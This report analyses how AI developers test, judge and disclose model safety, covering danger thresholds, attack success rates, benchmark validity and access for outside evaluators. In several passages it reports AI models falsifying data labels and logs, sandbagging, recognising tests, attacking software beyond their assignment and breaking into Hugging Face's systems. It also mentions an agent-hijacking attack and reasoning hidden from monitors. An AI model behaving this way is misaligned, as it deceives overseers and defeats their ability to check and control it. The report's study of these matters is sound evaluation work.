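In September 2026, Anthropic published system cards for two releases, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Both companies define such thresholds for the hazards they track and use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. The table shows one decision for each release. Anthropic's decisions concern chemical and biological weapons. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision, which concerns cybersecurity.

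| Model | Threshold | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Not reached | Weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2 | Not reached | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, and several of the same weaknesses |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical: can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance | Reached | A perfect score on known flaws in a public benchmark; two previously unknown flaws found in an internal test |

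OpenAI based its decision on what Astra did, which included finding two real, previously unknown flaws. This is good evidence that Astra can find such flaws, but OpenAI still had to judge whether that ability extends to "many well-protected systems". Anthropic based its decisions on tests its models failed, and a model can fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Anthropic holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

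A system card may report tests of several versions of a model. Anthropic ran its main risk and harmlessness tests on Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to measure the ability to run a simulated covert influence campaign. Removing safeguards makes sense in a test of dangerous abilities, because safeguards can fail. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated, but the finished product presumably blocks more of them.

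Developers may also change a model after testing it. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of model providers' documentation, therefore checks whether a reader can trace a safety evaluation to the version customers use.

Most of the tests in Anthropic's cards are its own. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own assessment of low risk. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card makes a similar statement about "external testing" but doesn't name the testers.

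Developers also differ in how much they disclose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, though he still found useful information in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on five kinds of information about whether overseers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Here, however, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much access to that reasoning helps a monitor. The topic has since become more pressing because of reports, described by Rediff, that Astra does some of its reasoning in internal computations that produce no readable text.

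### From test results to "low risk"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains in unusual detail the reasoning behind one of these verdicts, which concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight main claims. Two of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely".

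Anthropic gives four reasons for this second claim. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and the way it trained the models in question each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately reassuring reasons can together be very reassuring, but only if they are largely independent.

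Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of hidden misalignment are 1 to 4 before considering the evidence, and that each of the four reasons divides them by 3. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same observations of behaviour, and a misaligned model would have behaved well in all of them, they count as little more than one reason, which would reduce the odds only to 1 to 12, or about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem by listing as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

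The main claims use words such as "unlikely" instead of probabilities, so a reader can't calculate the overall risk from them.

Anthropic often extends a risk verdict from one model to another. It wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In July 2026 it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated "very low". The card for Opus 5.5 refers to the August report for its verdict of "low". Reusing verdicts saves repeating a long analysis for every release. But equal or lower capability doesn't establish that a new model is equally well aligned, so the comparison also needs evidence about the new model's behaviour. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported "no new concerning alignment properties".

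The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence" in places. It questions whether the behavioural measures capture alignment, and objects to Anthropic's reliance on AI models as judges. It does not claim that any of these problems shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than a worse score on an alignment test. Taking the incidents into account was reasonable, but the change shows how much the rating depends on judgement.

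Developers rely even more on judgement when a model is too capable for the tests to measure. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic could no longer use its usual methods to rule out that the model had reached a threshold for autonomous AI research, and relied on a survey of its employees instead. In *Claude Opus 5* he complains that models still get top marks on the autonomy tests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Outsiders have no access to the company's records, so they cannot repeat the measurement behind this precise-sounding claim.

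### Two counts of what developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. The indicators cover building and selling a model, from training data and energy use to whistleblower policies. The average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

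Companies tended to report risk evaluations, but often with too little detail about the method. A company could get the point for a reproducible risk evaluation only if it published the code and prompts. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the index as evidence that developers have become less open about the methods behind their safety claims. The comparison is weak evidence for that because the indicators and the companies both changed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed 36 and made some requirements stricter. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged only 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index team's summary, does report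 a decline in cooperation, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored each source's reporting on seven social-impact topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and moderators. A topic scored 0 if the source reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results.

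Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The 0.77 seems to include developers' later reports, because industry's release reports alone averaged 0.56. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations of each topic and included only peer-reviewed papers. A published paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in more detail than a release report that covers dozens of subjects. The scale also measures how detailed the description of a test is, not how good the test was.

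Neither study measures the quality of tests for catastrophic risks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with outside testers on subjects such as biosecurity. Anthropic averaged 0.51 on their scale, below OpenAI's 0.74, even though Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's system cards much fuller than OpenAI's. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic could write more than OpenAI about dangerous abilities and less about privacy or carbon emissions.

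The researchers also interviewed ten representatives of model developers about their reasons. One company representative said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others pointed out that some topics lack reliable evaluation methods, so companies don't always leave results out for strategic reasons.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

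Two common safety measures are the refusal rate (how often a model declines harmful requests) and the attack success rate (how often attempts to get past its safeguards succeed). Two developers' figures for either rate may measure quite different things.

The same model can score differently depending on which prompts a test uses. Suppose a model refuses 99% of openly harmful requests and 80% of disguised ones. If nine-tenths of the test requests are openly harmful and the rest are disguised, the model refuses 97.1% overall. If the two types are evenly split, it refuses 89.5%. A model can also score 100% by refusing everything, so readers need to know how often it refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reports results for both harmful and harmless requests for Opus 5.5.

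A judge, often another AI model, then decides which answers are harmful. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the safe answers will report an attack success rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true figure. Models can also confuse the judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Panfilov and colleagues in which models' dishonest answers fooled every output-based monitor tested.

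The number of attempts often makes the largest difference, as it does with pass@k. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Two developers with equally vulnerable models could therefore accurately report 2% and 87%, if the first counted single attempts and the second counted whether any of a hundred succeeded. The second figure better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker.

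Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 2% came from two prompts out of 100 that always work and 98 that never do, repeating each prompt a hundred times would still succeed on only 2% of them. Readers can't calculate the success rate at one number of attempts from the rate at another, so a developer has to report it at several.

Testers can also find no successful attack even when some attacks would work. If the true success rate were 1%, testers who made 300 independent attempts would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none succeed. At the same success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a very serious way around the model's safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how many people looked, how long they spent and how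 skilled they were.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded in a 2025 paper that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences" between attack success rates. The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of one model under identical conditions, as Anthropic does with Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

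A model's safety score can improve just because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. They found strong correlations for many of the benchmarks, which means that ranking models by those safety scores gives a similar order to ranking them by capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

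A truthfulness test may mostly reward a model for knowing more facts. A better-informed model may well mislead people less, so a higher score can still reflect a real improvement. But a developer that credits its safety work for the improvement needs to show that the model scores higher than others of similar ability.

Not all of Anthropic's recent safety results improved with capability. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, but it gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation between capability and safety scores.

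Later research has raised a more basic difficulty in deciding what counts as unsafe. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which the creators of 94% disclosed uncertainty about how to label the items. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who make such benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, described repeated training sessions and rounds of labelling because even clinical experts struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another said a benchmark should preserve such disagreement as information, since people in different parts of the world have different views of safety.

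The five interviewees often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one regularly updated his. Those in industry evaluated their own deployed systems with internal red-team tests, user logs and feedback, which companies rarely share, rather than with published benchmarks. One thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest that companies may base decisions on different evidence from the scores they publish.

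### Claims that outsiders cannot repeat

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test because its code and data are public. But a safety evaluation may come with only a summary figure, and a red-team report may be only a few paragraphs long. Verdicts about risks to society as a whole are the hardest to reproduce. They can influence governments, but outsiders often cannot trace them to any method.

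This ranking is the researchers' own assessment, and it does not apply to every safety test. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, few safety benchmark results came only from the developer. The argument is strongest for private tests of dangerous abilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model separately. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

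Developers have a serious reason for such secrecy. The materials for a test about biological weapons could help someone build one. Published questions could also end up in models' training data and contaminate later tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that test materials can be dangerous, but reply that a qualified independent reviewer can examine them in confidence, as ethics boards do with patients' records.

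STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers how developers' model reports should describe evaluations and explain what the results mean for the developer's decisions. It begins with chemical and biological risks. A developer can disclose much of this information without releasing the test questions. But even with a full description, readers have to trust that the developer ran the test as described.

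Vishwarupe and colleagues' own proposal, which draws on STREAM, deals with that problem by limiting what a developer may conclude from evidence nobody else has seen. It applies to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim and assign each to one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, enough to repeat the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
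| Controlled | The same kind of material, in confidence, to independent reviewers; a public summary and reasons for the secrecy | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards, and how uncertain each figure is. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, so authors could not avoid scrutiny simply by calling their evidence too dangerous to share.

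Under these rules, independent reviewers would have to see the evidence for a claim such as "Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2", at least in confidence. Anthropic already has a policy of giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. But companies publish system cards on their own websites, where a conference's rules do not apply. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect developers to cooperate because developers value the legitimacy of peer review, but a developer that finds the rules too strict could publish elsewhere. Confidential review would also begin as a pilot of at most five papers per conference cycle.

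## When does a low score on a test for dangerous abilities mislead?

A low score on a safety test is harder to interpret than a high one, even for a reviewer who sees every detail of the test. A developer wants its model to do well on a coding benchmark, so it has reason to look for whatever is holding the model back. But a high score on a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon can delay the model's release and require the developer to add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened such protections.

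A score on one of these tests is a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this point, and lists extra training, longer runs and different scaffolds among the changes that might reveal more ability. To conclude that a model is below a danger threshold, however, the developer needs an upper bound. A low score can provide one only if the developer has addressed the other explanations for failure.

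### Refusals and poor settings

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and ordinary scoring marks a refusal as wrong, so a model can score low on questions it is able to answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second score, which counts every refusal as correct, for each of the four tests it uses to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. The thresholds for these tests are based on how well human experts did.

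| Test | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge of lab work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra exceeds the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how its refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63%) and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct raises its score to 90%, which is above the threshold. If Astra had answered those 16 questions as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, which is also above the threshold.

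Counting refusals as correct probably overstates a model's ability, so testers can also use a helpful-only version with reduced safety training. When OpenAI did this for its tests of more advanced biological abilities, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary version, and 0.35 on a test about protein function, compared with 0.40. These differences are small, so refusals probably did not hide much ability on these two tests.

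Poor settings can hide more of a model's ability, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol played ARC-AGI-3 without its memory features. OpenAI investigated that result because it was surprisingly bad. If the same fault had lowered a score on a test for dangerous abilities, OpenAI would have had much less reason to look for it.

### Too few attempts, too little time

A low score can mislead when the test gives the model too little time. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser, with up to 64 sub-agents and no human ideas or guidance. Its first working attack took 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. It worked on a build that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

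The number of attempts matters in the same way. Suppose a model fails in all of n independent attempts. The highest true success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 20 attempts, p is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible |
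|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Thirty failures therefore allow a true success rate of up to about 10%.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 runs were enough to detect it, because the model falsified labels in 36 of them.

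The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test conditions are right. If the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, every attempt will fail for the same reason, however many the testers make. Readers also need to know the number of attempts. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that developers almost never publish the protocol behind a safety claim such as "External red team found no CBRN uplift above threshold", or the reasons for the threshold. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

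### Tests that differ from the real threat

Most biology tests for AI models consist of written questions, but making a virus takes practical laboratory skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

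The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI had no effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

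The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, doubling the odds of success would have meant an increase from 6.6% to about 12%, which the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting.

The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them or got partway. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the main comparison proved too weak, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.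 AI probably helped a little, but the trial doesn't prove it. An effect well above 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models and users.

The trial was easier than the real threat in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. But its result may also understate how much AI could help a determined person. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

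The trial's models are also out of date. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended in August 2025, so the result is weak evidence about a model released in September 2026. A developer's own tests can have a similar problem if they use an early version of the model. Apollo Research had three days to test a version of Astra that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative.

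Nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous abilities directly. OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology use harmless substitutes, such as predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is not directly relevant to the threat and that setting a passing score for such tests is difficult. It based the passing scores partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, but how much we can infer from this about its ability to design a pathogen depends on how good the substitutes are.

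### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes how such remarks became more common during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of responses in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although the training itself included none of these tests.

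On ability tests, the rate stayed at zero throughout. The 20.6% is therefore more a reason to doubt reassuring results about a model's behaviour than to doubt low scores on ability tests. However, broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model increased on both types of test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe a test of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Before answering questions, the model learns that a score above a certain level would stop its deployment, or, in a second version, that a score below that level would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. In that version, misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% of responses at the end of this training stage to 10.8% in the o3 that OpenAI released. The testers told the model about the consequences, so these rates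 do not show how often it would underperform in an ordinary test.

Later models often mention being tested. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes an increase for that model too, although Anthropic left its assessment of alignment risk at "very low". These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined with the 20.6% to show a trend.

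A model may also recognise a test without writing that it does. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not mention this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which the share of samples where o3 falsified logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7% by the time of its release. Reasoning about grading and monitoring also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model became more honest or stopped writing down its reasoning about being watched.

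OpenAI tried to check whether Astra behaved better than Sol because it recognised that it was being tested. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models, and an automated monitor flagged 53% fewer serious problems for Astra. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. This is good evidence that the difference did not come from the tasks in which a model mentioned a test, but OpenAI could not remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

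Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked external software projects that were not part of its assignment. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether that is how it behaves.

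For tests of ability, deliberate failure, or sandbagging, is the greater concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform without being detected when testers push it to. OpenAI does not claim that Astra did this in its tests for dangerous abilities, but developers can no longer rule out sandbagging just because their monitors detected none.

### Below, cannot rule out, treated as reached

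Developers draw three kinds of conclusion when a model has not clearly crossed a threshold:

| Conclusion | Example from 2026 | What the developer is claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement | The model lacks the ability |
| Cannot rule out | Astra and Critical in cybersecurity, on August 7 | The evidence does not exclude the ability |
| Treated as reached, as a precaution | Astra and High in biology | The model will get the stronger safeguards, whether or not it has the ability |

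"Below the threshold" is the boldest of these claims, because it requires an upper bound on the model's ability, and a single convincing demonstration of ability above the threshold would refute it. Anthropic made this kind of claim about Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons.

A developer can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" an ability whether it thinks the ability is 5% or 95% likely, so readers learn more from what the developer does next. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, it declared on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical.

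A developer can avoid having to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability by treating the model as if it has that ability, as a precaution. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. But OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests may be too easy to be informative, and it accepts that laboratory studies may change its conclusion. It made the same kind of decision about its earlier product ChatGPT agent, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the product had reached the threshold. Hong and colleagues found that models that had outperformed experts on written tests gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, which suggests that such decisions could overestimate the danger.

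### Could a developer exaggerate the danger?

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the models have the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released. That statement belongs in a risk assessment but would also work in an advertisement. About four weeks before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical.

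Some of the evidence for the Critical designation is open to doubt. Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench may be too high because of contamination. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. The security firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests in which Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, because OpenAI withholds the names of both products, which may still be vulnerable.

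But OpenAI itself raised the problem of contamination and built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. Irregular's results also support much of the claim. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Astra's failures on Irregular's hardened targets don't disprove the successes OpenAI's experts observed. If seven challenges of that difficulty are a random sample, failing all seven is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

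The designation also delayed OpenAI and restricted what it could sell, so it is less likely to have been purely a publicity exercise. But the designation didn't cause every delay. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks as a result. The organisations that maintain the affected software will provide a better check. OpenAI has reported the flaws to them, and they can confirm whether the flaws are real and how serious they are.

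## How can an outsider verify a published result?

Most outsiders start with only a published number and the developer's notes about it. How much they can verify depends on their access, which ranges from reading a web page to working in the company's offices.

### Checks that need no special access

Reading the documentation takes an hour or two and can show whether a comparison is fair. The useful details are often in footnotes. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI attached a note about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.7. But readers have to trust the developer's description, and sometimes there isn't one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its own benchmark, "Expert-SWE (Internal)", without disclosing what the tasks were or how it had vetted them.

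If the benchmark is public, an outsider can run it again. Testing a model once on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions costs about $50 if the model writes 10,000 tokens per question at $25 per million tokens. Long tasks cost far more. Astra's 99.9% run, for example, cost ARC Prize about $19,000. A matching score shows that the model on sale can reach the published result with the stated settings, but not whether the model had seen the questions in training or what the developer scored on benchmarks it didn't report. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the outsider may have used the wrong tools, as happened with gpt-oss.

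### Secret questions

The owner of a held-out test can run it on a model and publish the score, as ARC Prize does with its verified results. This prevents contamination and stops the developer from choosing which run to report. Readers pay nothing, but they have to trust the owner's questions, harness and scoring because they can't repeat the test.

Testing a commercial model also exposes the questions to its developer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 for this reason. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have included ARC Prize's private questions.

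Some benchmark owners publish part of the test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons divides them between a public practice set and a private official set (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Outsiders can repeat the practice test and look for a suspicious gap between a model's scores on the two sets.

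### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model did on a task, including its written reasoning if the developer allows it. Transcripts can show whether a model earned its score. METR had access to the raw reasoning when it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating.

The evaluator has to choose which transcripts to read. If the evaluator picks 300 at random and none contain cheating, the true rate of cheating is probably below 1%. If the developer picks the 300, the evaluator learns very little about the rest.

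There may also be too many to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated. They had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

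### Testing before release

Government institutes and a few nonprofits can test a model before the public gets it. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a result that a benchmark score would not have revealed. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first believed that attackers couldn't use them. But when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the full attack worked about half the time.

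But testers may not get the version that customers receive. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards before release to fix a problem, and the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI says its own external testers confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity attack. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public therefore has only OpenAI's word. This objection is fair for the final configuration, but not for the institute's other tests.

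OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR several things for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the coding harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR was mildly reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems to distinguish an honest model from one that hides its misbehavior, so a test before release can't do this.

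### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". The negotiations that followed were about who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that it redacts confidential information.

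Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
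| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
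| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content.

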